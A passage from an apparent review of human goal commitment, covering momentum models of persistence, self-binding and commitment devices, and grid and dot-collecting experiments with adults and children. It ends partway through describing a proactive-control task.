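Aenugu and O'Doherty fitted this model and several alternatives to each person's choices, and to the goals that people reported every third round. One alternative was the prospective agent with its learning rate and discount fitted to each person, which allows for people who plan ahead but learn the odds slowly. A hybrid model mixed the prospective agent's values with those of the agent that pursues the fullest suit. Another model, TD-persistence, learned which suit yielded the most tokens and tended to stick with it, ignoring how full the suits were. All these models included a fixed cost of switching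 and a term that made a suit more attractive the more often the player had recently chosen it. The momentum model could therefore fit better than the others only by explaining something beyond a tendency to repeat choices.

The momentum model fitted best in all the experiments, both on measures that penalise extra parameters and in predicting blocks left out of the fitting. In the first experiment it beat TD-persistence for 72 per cent of players, but for only 58 per cent of those who knew the split. The remaining 42 per cent completed more suits than the other informed players, as one would expect of people who largely disregarded past progress.

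The momentum model's better fit is weaker evidence because two of the losing models, the slow-learning prospective agent and the hybrid, also reproduced the main findings. Both favoured the fullest suit roughly as people did. The fourth experiment, with 39 players, therefore gave the suits different lengths of 4, 6 and 8 tokens. A player with two of four cats and six of eight cars needs two more tokens for either suit, but by the momentum model's measure she has completed 50 per cent of one and 75 per cent of the other. After fitting, the prospective and hybrid models chose the short cat suit too often. People showed no such preference, and neither did the momentum model, which matched their choices more closely overall. However, it failed to capture people's relative neglect of the six-token suit when the odds were similar.

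### When momentum costs little

To find out when valuing goals this way is a disadvantage, Aenugu and O'Doherty simulated many versions of the game, using the best settings for the momentum and prospective agents in each. The two agents did about equally well when the token probabilities changed by small random steps, but the momentum agent fell behind when the probabilities abruptly swapped places every 30 rounds.

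The size of the steps explains much of this. The best suit began with a chance of 70 to 80 per cent and the others with 20 to 30 per cent. If each step had a standard deviation of 0.025, that gap would typically last about 200 rounds, enough to finish about 20 suits, so the suit with the most progress would nearly always still be the best one to pursue. With swaps every 30 rounds, an agent finishes about three suits before a swap can suddenly make its part-filled suit a bad prospect.

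Aenugu and O'Doherty conclude that momentum is an efficient shortcut where the recent past predicts the near future well. Their simulations support this for gradual change in this game. The simulations do not show that people's surroundings usually change gradually, or that people rely less on momentum when change is abrupt. The fishing game, with its frequent jumps, is closer to abrupt change, and everybody who played it persisted too long.

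### Perseverance, sunk cost, habit and stickiness

In all these games, people continue when they would do better to stop. Goal perseverance is one possible explanation, but there are at least four others, and their predictions differ most when someone has chosen a goal but has not yet spent anything on it.

| Explanation | What keeps the person on course | Just after choosing, with nothing invested | Later on |
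|---|---|---|---|
| Goal perseverance | Having settled on the goal | She already resists switching | She may change the means and keep the goal |
| Sunk-cost effect | Time, money or effort already spent | She switches freely | Resistance grows with spending, even if it achieved nothing |
| Habit | Long repetition of an action | She switches freely in an unfamiliar task | She repeats the action even when she no longer wants the result |
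| Choice stickiness | Having recently made the same choice | She already resists switching | The pull fades once she chooses something else |
| Momentum | Progress and its rate | She switches freely | A part-finished goal draws her back |

The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to let past spending influence a decision, even though the spending cannot be recovered and so should not matter. One common explanation is that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, so people carry on in the hope of recovering what they have lost. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, point out that this explanation is incomplete, because people also resist switching when they have invested nothing, as in Chu and Schulz's kitten stories.

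Some of what a person has already put into a task still has value, so it isn't a sunk cost. Octopus already in the net brings the player closer to filling it, and the tree-search model rightly counts it. The sunk-cost effect would be any additional reluctance to start again that comes from the trials spent catching it. Two players might each hold 12 units, one after two good trials and the other after six poor ones. A sunk-cost effect should make the second player more reluctant than the first to start again, whereas momentum should make her less reluctant, because her progress has been slower.

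Holton describes the standard test for habit. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then lets it eat until it no longer wants any. An animal pursuing the food as a goal stops pressing, but after very long training an animal may keep pressing out of habit. Players in the fishing game were more like the goal-directed animal, since they still reacted when their current creature became scarce. Both games also prevented players from simply repeating a movement. The creatures changed places on the screen every trial, and each suit in the token game had two cards, which appeared unpredictably.

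Choice stickiness is harder to distinguish from perseverance, because both can take effect as soon as a person has chosen. But stickiness does not depend on why she chose, so it does not explain why some people in the kitten experiments dropped a character who no longer needed help, or why people overlooked a glut of crab while still noticing a shortage of octopus. It also does not easily explain why players in the token game returned to their fullest suit after leaving it, even though their most recent choices had been for another suit.

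Momentum has the opposite limitation, because every suit has the same value in the model before any progress, so choosing one cannot create a commitment. The model also wrongly predicts that the 35 of 50 grid players who persisted after the engineered drift would switch, since the drift had left them closer to the restaurant they had given up. The token game may measure something other than commitment to a chosen goal. The fullest suit was normally one the player had often chosen, so she could have been attached to her own choice or simply to a nearly complete set. Starting the game with one randomly selected suit half full would help separate these explanations, because a player driven by momentum would favour that suit at once, while one who sticks to her own decisions would not.

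### Persistence as a nuisance parameter

Models of decision-making often include a number for persistence, under names such as "stickiness" or "over-staying". As Holton, Niv and O'Reilly observe, modellers usually treat it as a nuisance, something to allow for and not to explain. The models fitted to the token game show why they include it. In each of them, the chance of keeping the current goal is

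P(stay) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + k + βA)))

where A is how much more the current goal is worth than the best alternative, c is the fixed cost of switching, and k reflects recent choices. Without c and k, the model would have to attribute all repetition to A. It would then credit a player who repeats her choices out of inertia with valuing the goal more than she does, or with being slow to learn that it had lost its value. A researcher who wants to measure values or learning has good reason to keep these terms.

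A fixed c is not enough on its own, because it is the same at the start of a net as at the end, although players grew more reluctant to switch as they went along. The researcher also can't tell from c what would make a player switch. Three players could have the same c even if one has stopped looking at the alternatives, another hates to waste her catch, and the third regards the matter as settled. Highlighting a better offer might persuade the first to switch, and letting players keep their catch might persuade the second, but neither would necessarily persuade the third.

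Aenugu and O'Doherty similarly complain that the fishing study measures each player's persistence as a departure from the tree-search model without explaining it. Their own model explains the part of the persistence in their game that depends on progress. It still needs the terms c and k for the rest, which would include any commitment that begins with the choice itself.

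## Self-binding by giving up options

Self-binding means choosing a path that rules out alternatives one could have kept open. The best-known example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and still get home. A person walking to a restaurant can bind herself by taking a route on which the other restaurant soon stops being worth the walk. She acts before anything changes, whereas a person who turns back towards her first restaurant after a gust of wind is resisting a change that has already happened. A reward-maximising planner with settled preferences can never gain by self-binding.

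### Why losing an option never helps the planner

Let A be the set of actions available in state s, and B the smaller set that remains after someone removes a few. Whatever the rewards are,

max { Q(s, a) : a in B } ≤ max { Q(s, a) : a in A }

Suppose some actions are removed from a set A, leaving a smaller set B. The best action in B is also in A, so a reward-maximising planner could have taken it anyway. The same is true over a series of choices. Any way of acting that remains possible after the removal was possible before it, so no state gains value. If the planner would not have used the removed actions, the value stays the same. The planner may therefore accept the removal, but it would never give up reward to bring it about.

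Suppose the eastern restaurant shuts while the woman stands in the middle of the three-cell strip. If every step succeeds, she loses nothing, because the western restaurant is still worth 26.94. If one step in ten carries her the opposite way, the middle cell is worth 26.37 with both restaurants open and 25.75 with only the western one. The closure lowers the value by about 0.6 units because a slip to the east no longer takes her to an open restaurant.

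This proof depends on several assumptions. The woman must rank the outcomes tomorrow as she does today, and she must choose the best available option. Options she turns down must not make her worse off, whether through the effort of thinking about them or through longing for them. Nobody else may treat her differently because she is bound, as an opponent in a negotiation might if she could no longer give way. At least one of these assumptions must be false in any theory where self-binding helps.

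### Two equally short ways to dinner

Cheng and colleagues looked for self-binding on the grid by giving players a choice between a fixed-future path, which leads efficiently to only one destination, and an open-ended path, which still leads efficiently to both. Suppose a map has no barriers, and one restaurant is 10 cells to the right of the start and 5 up, while the other is 5 to the right and 10 up. A player who has gone 5 right and 2 up is 8 steps from each. After another step up, the player is 7 steps from both. After a step right instead, the player is 7 steps from the first restaurant but 9 from the second. A player heading for the first restaurant can take either step without lengthening the trip.

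In the experiments, the researchers placed barriers so that players had to meet a crossroad of this kind before reaching a restaurant. In the experiment that ended with the push back into the ambiguity zone, twenty students each played 240 crossroad maps, mixed with 48 others that helped disguise the purpose. The crossroad came after 0, 1, 2, 4 or 6 steps, with 48 maps for each. On some maps one restaurant was a step or two closer, which gave players a reason to look before moving, but the analysis used only the maps where the distances were equal.

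When the crossroad came at once or after a single step, players took the fixed-future path slightly less than half the time, which could easily be chance. They took it 65 per cent of the time after two steps, 86 per cent after four and 80 per cent after six. The planner favoured neither path at any distance. Cheng and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that intentions take time to form. If so, they form quickly, since the preference was no stronger after six steps than after four.

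Bratman had treated self-binding as limited to special cases, so finding it in a simple game was unexpected. Cheng and colleagues therefore preregistered a second experiment and ran it online, paying players a bonus for taking fewer steps. They compared maps with a crossroads at the start to maps with one after four steps, and each player played eight of each.

They also added a control group, because people might prefer one turning for reasons unrelated to commitment, such as the arrangement of the barriers around it. For this group, the researchers kept every barrier in place but moved each restaurant one cell farther away horizontally and one vertically, so both turnings at the crossroad led efficiently to both restaurants. The preference for one turning should have disappeared in this group if it came from wanting to close off a restaurant, but not if people simply liked that turning.

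| Steps before the crossroad | Fixed-future path, first experiment (20 players) | Fixed-future path, online (31 players) | Same turning with both paths open-ended, online (30 players) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 34% | 45% |
| 1 | 44% | not tested | not tested |
| 2 | 65% | not tested | not tested |
| 4 | 86% | 64% | 48% |
| 6 | 80% | not tested | not tested |

The late preference for the fixed-future path appeared again, but at 64 per cent it was well below the 86 per cent that laboratory players reached at the same distance. The laboratory players saw twelve times as many maps and may have settled into a routine. The online maps also offered more varied routes to the crossroad. The control group showed no reliable preference in either condition, so the arrangement of the barriers alone does not explain the effect.

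Moving the restaurants also changed where the second restaurant lies relative to the crossroad. In the example without barriers, it is straight ahead of a player moving up at the crossroad, and after the move it is one column to the side. A habit of walking straight at a restaurant would therefore affect the two groups differently. But that habit favours the open-ended path, so it could have contributed to the 34 per cent and not to the 64.

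### Commitment avoidance or a quick decision

The 34 per cent in the online experiment was reliably below one half. Cheng and colleagues call this "commitment avoidance". They think people who have not had time to decide keep both restaurants available until they make up their minds, rather than choosing at random.

Players who decided *immediately* could produce much the same figure. Suppose each player who starts at a crossroad picks a restaurant at random and doesn't care which efficient route she takes. Half the players pick the restaurant that only the open-ended path serves, so they take that path. The other half can use either path and divide evenly between them. The fixed-future path then gets 25 per cent of the choices, although nobody has avoided a commitment. If both paths are open-ended, each gets 50 per cent. If some players pick a restaurant first and others just pick a step,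 the fixed-future path would get between 25 and 50 per cent of the choices on the first kind of map, as it did with the real players. Asking players which restaurant they had in mind before their first move would help to separate the two explanations.

The late preference is harder to explain this way. A player who has picked a restaurant never needs the fixed-future path, because the open-ended one leads there just as quickly. If she didn't care about the route, she would take the fixed-future path at most half the time. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point against a model that picks one goal at random and pursues it until it gets there. This model keeps pursuing its goal after a disturbance, as people do, but nothing in it favours closing off the other goal.

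### How much the players gave up

The two paths were equally long, so players who bound themselves did not clearly forgo any reward, but broke a tie in a consistent direction. A planner that always chose the more decisive of two equally good steps would earn just as much as one that chose between them at random, and would behave more like the players. The crossroad results are therefore stronger evidence against the softmax rule, which makes equally valuable actions equally likely, than against reward maximisation. The engineered drift on the open map was a stricter test, because players who persisted there walked two extra steps.

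The planner's formula suggests how weak the preference could be. With β at 2.5, a planner would take the fixed-future path 86 per cent of the time if that path carried a bonus of 0.73 units, and 64 per cent if the bonus were 0.23. With 11 steps to go, a planner delayed by one step loses about 1.06 units. A detour on the grid adds at least two steps, and even with the larger bonus a planner would accept a two-step detour only about 4 per cent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because Cheng and colleagues did not fit β to their players. Lengthening the fixed-future path by two steps would directly test whether people will accept a longer route in order to be bound.

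The tie was also not quite exact. In both crossroad experiments, one move in 15 went astray and pushed the figure into one of the seven other neighbouring cells. A push can leave the second restaurant closer than the first, and a player on the open-ended path is better placed to benefit. In the example without barriers, a single push cannot help a player heading for the first restaurant in this way until she has gone 5 right and 5 up, where both restaurants are 5 steps away. Two of the seven possible pushes would then leave the second restaurant two steps closer than the first. The chance of either push is 1/15 × 2/7, or about 1 in 50, so the expected saving is about 0.04 steps.

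The option value at the crossroad is roughly 0.05 in the planner's units, which would raise its use of the open-ended path from 50 to about 53 per cent. The barriers on the real maps alter the details, but the simulated planner showed no measurable preference there. Players' late preference was for the fixed-future path, the opposite of what the option value favours, so those who took it gave up a little insurance, probably without noticing. At a crossroad on the first step, the option value favours the path that two-thirds of players took, but it is far too small to explain their preference.

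### Ulysses and the later self

Ulysses had a different reason to bind himself. The player expects to like both restaurants as much at the end of the walk as at the start, and neither is a mistake from the standpoint of someone who chose the other. Before sailing, Ulysses wanted to get home more than he wanted to steer for the Sirens, but he expected their song to reverse this preference. A resolution to sail on might have given him a further reason to do so, but unlike the ropes, it would not have removed the option of steering for the Sirens.

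Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, brought this problem into economics. People who foresee that they will abandon a plan can precommit by arranging things now so that they have to carry it out later. Strotz advised those who can't precommit to look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". He also showed that, without further assumptions, people will stick to their original plan only if they discount the future exponentially, as the planner in an MDP does with its single factor γ.

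Hyperbolic discounting is the standard example of a discount that leads people to abandon their plans. A reward of size A that arrives after a delay D has the present value

A / (1 + kD)

where k sets how impatient the person is. Suppose she can have £20 on day 10 or £30 on day 12. With k at 1 per day, which is exaggerated to make the effect easy to see, her valuations change as the dates approach. The last two columns show an exponential discounter with γ at 0.9 per day.

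| Day of judging | £20 on day 10, hyperbolic | £30 on day 12, hyperbolic | £20 on day 10, exponential | £30 on day 12, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 2.31 | 6.97 | 8.47 |
| 7 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 14.58 | 17.71 |
| 10 | 20.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 | 24.30 |

The exponential discounter always values the £30 at 1.215 times the £20, so she never changes her mind. The hyperbolic discounter prefers the £30 until day 7 and the £20 after that. Economists call this change of mind dynamic inconsistency. Shefrin (2025) gives the everyday case of people who put a job off until tomorrow and, when tomorrow comes, put it off again.

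On day 0, the hyperbolic discounter has good reason to give up the £20. If she keeps both options, she will take the £20, which is worth 1.82 to her on day 0. If she cancels it, she will receive the £30, which is worth 2.31. The inequality fails because her preferences when she values the set of options differ from her preferences when she chooses from it.

### Foreseeing one's own bias

Whether someone binds herself depends on whether she expects her preferences to reverse. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) compares "naive" agents, who expect to behave sensibly from tomorrow on, with "sophisticated" agents, who know they won't. Both kinds inflate immediate costs by a factor b and leave later costs unchanged.

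One of their examples, adapted from the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, concerns a job that becomes more burdensome the longer it waits. The burden is 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, and b is 2, so doing the job today always feels twice as burdensome as it is. On Thursday, the naive agent compares a felt burden of 2 now with 1.5 on Friday, and waits, expecting to do the job then. On Friday, she compares 3 now with 2.25 on Saturday, so she waits again and does the job when it is most burdensome. The sophisticated agent foresees on Thursday that she would put the job off again on Friday. She therefore compares 2 now with 2.25 on Saturday, and does the job on Thursday.

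Removing an option affects the two agents differently. If Saturday becomes impossible, the naive agent does the job on Friday, at a cost of 1.5 instead of 2.25. The sophisticated agent had been doing the job earlier to avoid putting it off until Saturday. Now she can rely on herself to finish on Friday, so she waits until then, and her cost rises from 1 to 1.5. A well-meant restriction can therefore harm someone who was already managing her own weakness, at least if it removes the wrong option.

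Kleinberg and colleagues generalise this by representing a task as a network of situations connected by possible steps. When the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest cost, a sophisticated agent's cost is never more than b times the minimum, whereas a naive agent's can grow exponentially with the size of the network. When the aim is to collect rewards along the way, a naive agent always gets at least 1/b of the best total, while a sophisticated one may get an exponentially small fraction. They model a commitment device as the removal of steps from the network before the agent sets out, and prove that removing a small, well-chosen fraction of the steps greatly improves the worst-case result for a sophisticated agent collecting rewards. Removing steps could not improve the result for a planner whose preferences stayed the same.

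### Commitment devices in use

In a laboratory study of precommitment, *Restricting Temptations*, people were more likely to get a larger, later reward when they could rule out the smaller, sooner one in advance than when they had to resist it by willpower. This held in a group of 58 people and again in a group of 20. The benefit was greatest for those who gave in most often when relying on willpower, although they also had the most room to improve.

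*Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) cites a field experiment in large online courses, where students could set a daily limit on distracting internet use. This commitment device raised study time by 24 per cent and completion by 40 per cent. Students with consistent preferences who always acted on them could have kept to the limit without the device. The gains suggest that many students had inconsistent preferences or did not always act on them, though such a device may also help by reminding people of their plans.

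People who take up a commitment do not always benefit from it. The economist Anett John ran a study in the Philippines and reviewed similar trials. According to a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, often more than half of the people who adopted a commitment failed to follow through, and many paid penalties or had their savings frozen as a result. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a fully sophisticated agent would not make this mistake, because she never sets out for a reward that she will later abandon. People who adopt a commitment and then fail seem to know that they have a problem but to underestimate it. In the model, an agent who underestimates her bias can do as badly as a naive agent, while overestimating it protects her.

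### Temptation without a change of mind

Someone can want fewer options even if she expects to make the right choice. Gul and Pesendorfer, in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider a person deciding what to have for lunch, a vegetarian dish or a hamburger. They describe her preferences over whole menus, and they say that she has a preference for commitment if she strictly prefers part of a menu to all of it. In their model, the value of a menu M is

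U(M) = max { u(x) + v(x) : x in M } − max { v(y) : y in M }

where u measures how good a dish is by her own cool judgement and v how tempting it is at the table. She picks the dish with the highest sum of the two, and she pays for resisting the most tempting dish on the menu.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 6 and v = 3. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10, and one with only the hamburger is worth 6. From the full menu she chooses the vegetarian dish, because its u + v is 10 and the hamburger's is 9, but resisting the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 3, to 7. She would therefore rather eat somewhere that doesn't serve hamburgers, even though she wouldn't order one. If the hamburger's temptation, v, rises to 5, she orders it, and the full menu is worth 6, the same as the hamburger-only menu.

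The diner in this model does not change her mind between booking the table and ordering. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, therefore present the model as a time-consistent alternative to present bias, one that can produce the same reversals and also allows for self-control. The inequality fails for a different reason here, because a dish that nobody orders can still reduce the value of lunch.

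Their formula implies that combining two menus can never be worse than both of them, a property known as set betweenness. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation Driven Preferences*, object that this rules out plausible kinds of temptation. For example, a dieter may not know whether she will crave crisps or cake. A menu of salad and crisps is risky only on days when she craves crisps, and a menu of salad and cake only on days when she craves cake. A menu with all three is risky on both kinds of day, so she could reasonably prefer either of the smaller menus.

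People with good self-control may also avoid the struggle. In *The skill of self-control*, Bermúdez (2021) argues that the more skilled a person is at resisting temptation, the less often she uses the skill, because she learns to prevent the temptation from arising.

### Arranging a task around one's habits

The Bellman equation assumes that the agent will always take the best action later, even when the model lets her choose erratically. Suppose the woman on the strip is beside the western restaurant and β is only 0.1. She steps west 64 per cent of the time and turns back 36 per cent of the time, so even if she never slips again, her next step is worth 27.90 on average, not the 29.97 that the equation gives. A wall behind her would raise the average to 29.97. Someone who knows that she is unreliable can therefore gain by giving up an option, even though her preferences stay the same.

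In *Model based planners reflect on their model-free propensities* (2021), Moran, Keramati and Dolan tested whether people take their own unreliability into account. Participants first learnt the favourite animal and vegetable of each of four people. They then made 300 quick choices between two of these people, receiving the chosen person's animal and vegetable, either of which could bring bonus points. After every ten choices, they saw the vegetables of two people who shared a favourite animal, and decided which vegetable would pay off 75 per cent of the time and which 25 per cent.

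A planner that expects to choose perfectly is indifferent between the two settings, because it will pick whichever person has the better vegetable. Swapping the vegetables changes only which person it picks. But participants also had a habit of going back to people who had recently brought them points, even when those points came from an animal that another person would have supplied just as well. Someone who foresees this habit should give the better vegetable to the person she is likely to pick anyway.

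Participants tended to allow for their own habits. If they had won animal points from the person whose vegetable they had favoured, they were more likely to favour that vegetable again. Animal points from the other person in the pair had no such effect. Since both people shared the animal, animal points should not have affected this choice for a planner that ignored its habits. Participants with stronger habits also made more allowance for them (correlation 0.56).

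Like the players at a crossroad, these participants chose between options that a perfect planner would value equally. But here their choice made sense, because a setting that matched their habits protected them from their own mistakes.

### Which assumption each account gives up

All four accounts of binding against temptation or error can keep numerical rewards. They differ in what else they ask the modeller to change.

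| Account | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting | Rewards attached to outcomes | A ranking of outcomes that stays the same as time passes |
| Sophisticated present bias | Rewards, costs and accurate foresight | A single agent with one objective throughout the task |
| Temptation preferences | Maximisation and consistency over time | Rewards that depend only on the option chosen |
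| Planning around habits | Ordinary rewards and discounting | The expectation of choosing the best action later |

None of them explains why players at the crossroad preferred the fixed-future path. The restaurants were equally good and equally distant, so any discount function gives them the same value, and neither offers an earlier pleasure that could reverse a player's ranking. Temptation preferences also predict indifference. If both restaurants have the same u and the same v, the temptation terms cancel, and keeping both is worth as much as keeping one. A player who expected to waver should even have preferred the open-ended path, where she could change her mind without taking extra steps while both restaurants remained equally close.

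People also bind themselves in other tasks where they are seldom tempted. In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants could commit in advance to working or waiting for a larger reward. Many did, although those who chose that reward without committing rarely gave it up. The researchers' explanation is that ruling out the smaller reward made the larger one more attractive to pursue, because nothing competed with it. On the grid, the fixed-future path might similarly save a player from thinking about the second restaurant. It also lets an onlooker see sooner where the player is going, which fits the proposal by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self*, that private commitments have a social origin.

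## Planning the next goal before the present one is reached

A person can commit to her next goal before reaching the present one, which Cheng and colleagues call a temporal leap. For example, the woman walking to the western restaurant may already have decided to go to a concert afterwards, although she hasn't thought about what to eat. Players who bound themselves at a crossroad closed off a rival to their current goal, whereas a temporal leap concerns the next goal, whose rivals may not have appeared yet.

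### Distant steps and near ones

Bratman's partial plans let people plan a later goal before reaching the present one, because such plans can fix distant steps and leave nearer ones open. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who has no plans for next week but has decided to fly to Paris for the next Olympics and then visit the Louvre. Her distant future is therefore easier to predict than her coming week. The trip gives her museum visit a definite starting point, so she can plan the visit without knowing what she will do in the meantime.

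A reward-maximising planner can have a predictable distant future too. If one restaurant in town is far better than the rest, the planner will almost certainly end up there, whichever streets it takes. But it chooses afresh in every state, so when a new option appears, it compares that option with the existing one on reward and distance alone. Someone who has made a temporal leap should favour the option already in her plan.

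### A game with two dots

In the last of their grid experiments, Cheng and colleagues had 20 adults steer a figure around an open map in a game resembling Pac-Man. The map always showed two dots. When a player ate one, the other stayed where it was and a new dot appeared elsewhere. Each trial was therefore a choice between an old dot, visible throughout the previous trip, and a new one. Nothing pushed the figure off course in this game.

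The computer placed each new dot at the same distance as the old one, or 1, 3 or 5 steps closer or farther away. There were 45 trials of each of these seven kinds, 315 in all. The computer put the two dots in directions as different as the map allowed, so players could not easily approach both at once. The instructions were to eat as many dots as possible in a given time, and did not distinguish old dots from new ones.

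When the dots were equally far away, people's odds of choosing the old one were 1.34 to 1, or about 57 per cent. The confidence interval for the odds was 1.08 to 1.65, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 62 per cent. The planner showed no such bias, with odds of 0.93 to 1 and an interval that included even odds.

Distance influenced people much more than age did. Each step by which the old dot was closer multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.76. The regression that Cheng and colleagues fitted to all the trials amounts to

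P(old) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.47 + 0.56x)))

where x is the number of steps by which the old dot is closer, and is negative when the old dot is farther away.

| Position of the old dot | Chance of choosing it, from the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 5 steps farther than the new dot | 9% |
| 3 steps farther | 23% |
| 1 step farther | 48% |
| Equally far | 62% |
| 1 step closer | 74% |
| 3 steps closer | 90% |
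| 5 steps closer | 96% |

If people had no preference for old dots, the middle row would be 50 per cent. They reached 50 per cent when the old dot was almost one step farther away, so the preference was modest. According to the curve, players walked about a third of a step farther per dot than they needed to, nearly all of it because they chose imprecisely between distances. The preference for old dots added only about 0.02 steps per dot, or some six steps over the whole session.

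The clearest sign of the preference comes from the trials where one dot was five steps farther than the other. Players took the farther dot 17 per cent of the time when it was old and 4 per cent of the time when it was new. The 4 per cent gives an idea of how often people chose the longer trip through carelessness, so the age of the dot accounts for roughly 13 percentage points. In both cases, the great majority went to the nearer dot. (Cheng and colleagues print a p-value of 0.001 for the difference, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.01.)

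The observed 17 per cent is nearly twice the 9 per cent the curve predicts. A few players who went back for the old dot almost regardless of distance could produce this gap, even if everyone else had only a slight preference for it. The average would then describe neither group well. Plotting each player's choices separately would show whether this happened.

### One dot or the whole sequence

The players and the planner had different tasks. Players had to collect as many dots as they could, which is a long-horizon problem because each choice of dot affects where the next trip starts. According to the article's supplement, the planner's problem ended as soon as it reached either dot, so nothing that would happen afterwards could affect its choice. Its rewards, discount and β were the same as in the other experiments.

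This difference would undermine the comparison if someone planning the whole sequence had a good reason to prefer old dots. Cheng and colleagues did not run such a planner, but the rules of the game suggest that it would have had none. Suppose the old dot is a steps away, the new dot is b steps away, and the two dots are D steps apart. A player who eats the old dot first then stands D steps from the new one. A player who eats the new dot first stands D steps from the old one. The computer sets the next dot's distance at D plus a difference d, drawn from the same seven values in either case. If the player takes the nearer dot on the following trial, the expected number of steps for two dots is

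Old dot first: a + E[min(D, D + d)]

New dot first: b + E[min(D, D + d)]

The second term is the same in both lines. With seven equally likely differences, it equals D − 9/7, or about D − 1.3. If both dots are 8 steps away and 14 steps apart, a player can expect to eat two dots in about 20.7 steps whichever she takes first. If the old dot is five steps farther away than the other, taking it first adds five steps to the expected total, because the next trip has the same expected length either way.

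Beyond the second dot, the symmetry is only approximate, because the edges of the map limit where later dots can appear. A player near a corner has fewer possible dots ahead of her than a player in the middle. This could favour one of two equally distant dots on a particular map, but there is no obvious reason for it to usually favour the older one. The effect would also be tiny with the discount that Cheng and colleagues used, since a dot 30 steps away counts for only about 4 per cent of its full reward. Running a planner that collects a long series of dots on the same maps would show whether the edges usually favour the older dot.

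The shorter horizon therefore probably does not explain why people and the planner differed, but it does affect what the players' preference can mean. A player knows from the instructions that a new dot will appear whenever she eats one. If she settles on the old dot before the new one appears, she does so while it is the only dot available, knowing that she will soon have another option. Her decision is less like choosing between two dots than assuming that the only one she can see will be her next goal.

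### A head start for the old dot

Players also set off sooner towards old dots. When the two dots were equally far away, players took an average of 353 milliseconds to make their first move towards an old dot and 405 towards a new one. Across all distances, the averages were 347 and 406 milliseconds. Cheng and colleagues conclude that players were more prepared to go to the old dot, as they would be if they had already planned the trip.

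A player who had planned nothing might show the same difference, because the old dot's position was available throughout the previous trip, while the new dot appeared only as that trip ended. She has to notice and locate the new dot before she can head for it, and 52 milliseconds is not much time for that. The two restaurants in the earlier experiments appeared together, so neither had this advantage.

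The head start could make the preference sensible. Players were asked to get as many dots as possible in a given *time*, but the planner counts only moves and takes no time to look at the map. If two dots are equally far away, the one a player can set off for sooner is the better choice. This explanation works for ties and perhaps for a difference of one step, but not for five extra steps, which take half a second even at ten key presses a second.

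A player in a hurry might still take the longer trip because she set off before comparing the distances. This counts as a temporal leap if she was carrying out an earlier decision to go to the old dot next, but not if she just headed for the first dot she could locate. A pause after each dot would help to separate these possibilities, much as the two-second and five-second pauses did after the engineered drift. A preference that came only from haste would disappear during the pause, whereas a plan could survive it.

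Cheng and colleagues also used inverse planning to measure how quickly an observer could identify the destination of trips between equally distant dots. The observer identified old dots sooner, with a reliable gap from about 7 to 47 per cent of the way along the trip. The planner's trips showed no such gap, so the layout of the dots does not explain it. Players seem to have taken more decisive routes to old dots from the start, which fits the idea that they had planned them in advance. The gap could also arise if players hesitated over new dots because they had only just seen them.

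A simple habit of pressing the same arrow key repeatedly is easier to rule out. The dot left over from a trip is often behind the player, because the two dots were in different directions when she set off. If the map has room, the next new dot appears on a different side of her from the leftover dot. A player with this habit would therefore tend to end up at the new dot, but the observed preference is for the leftover one.

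### Five-year-olds and six-year-olds

Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *The development of commitment*, used the same game to find out when this preference develops. They describe a child building a castle from blocks. She has laid only the base when she notices a gold sticker and decides to put it on the spire. Later she sees another decoration that would do, but she keeps to the sticker, although she has not yet worked out what goes between the base and the spire.

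Infants respond to other people's intentional actions well before their first birthday, so Zhai and colleagues thought commitment might develop just as early. They also considered that it might develop only once children can control their attention well enough to ignore distractions. Many children begin to manage this at about six, so the researchers recruited 25 five-year-olds and 25 six-year-olds from two kindergartens in Hangzhou.

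The experimenters told the children that the dots would never run out and asked them to eat the dots as quickly as possible. Each child played up to nine rounds of 21 trials and earned a sticker for each round. The 20 adults from the earlier experiment served as a comparison.

| Group | Old dot chosen, all distances | Old dot chosen, equal distances |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-olds | 44.2% | 41.6% |
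| Six-year-olds | 56.6% | 58.4% |
| Adults | 56.5% | 59.8% |

Six-year-olds chose old dots about as often as adults did, and reliably more than half the time. Five-year-olds chose them less often than either group. The evidence that five-year-olds preferred new dots is weaker than the evidence that they differed from six-year-olds. Over all distances, five-year-olds chose old dots 44.2 per cent of the time, with a confidence interval of 37 to 51 per cent, which includes an even split. Zhai and colleagues report a p-value of 0.046, but this appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.09.

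The adult finding came from only 20 people, and when Cheng and colleagues studied commitment again in 2025, they repeated the engineered drift but not the dot game. The results from six-year-olds show that the preference can appear again in a separate sample, although some of the same researchers ran the adult and child studies, with nearly the same game.

Zhai and colleagues also point out that the physical effort of switching cannot explain the preference. The new dot appears before the player has moved towards the old one, so she has no movement to undo, though she could still have a mental plan to replace.

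### Keeping a goal in mind

Zhai and colleagues suggest that five-year-olds choose differently because the sudden appearance of a new dot captures their attention. Older children and adults can resist this through proactive control, which means keeping relevant information in mind before they need it and directing their attention accordingly. Younger children rely more on reactive control, which begins only when a conflict arises.

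To measure proactive control, the researchers gave 49 of the 50 children a second task. In each trial, a child saw a dog or a duck for half a second, a blank screen for one second, and then a cat or a frog. The child had to press one key if a cat followed a dog and another key otherwise. A cat followed a dog in 55 per cent of trials. After a duck, a child who keeps it in mind during the blank screen knows that the first key will be wrong whichever animal comes next, while a child who waits for the second animal may see a cat and press the first key out of habit.

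Each child's score was

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

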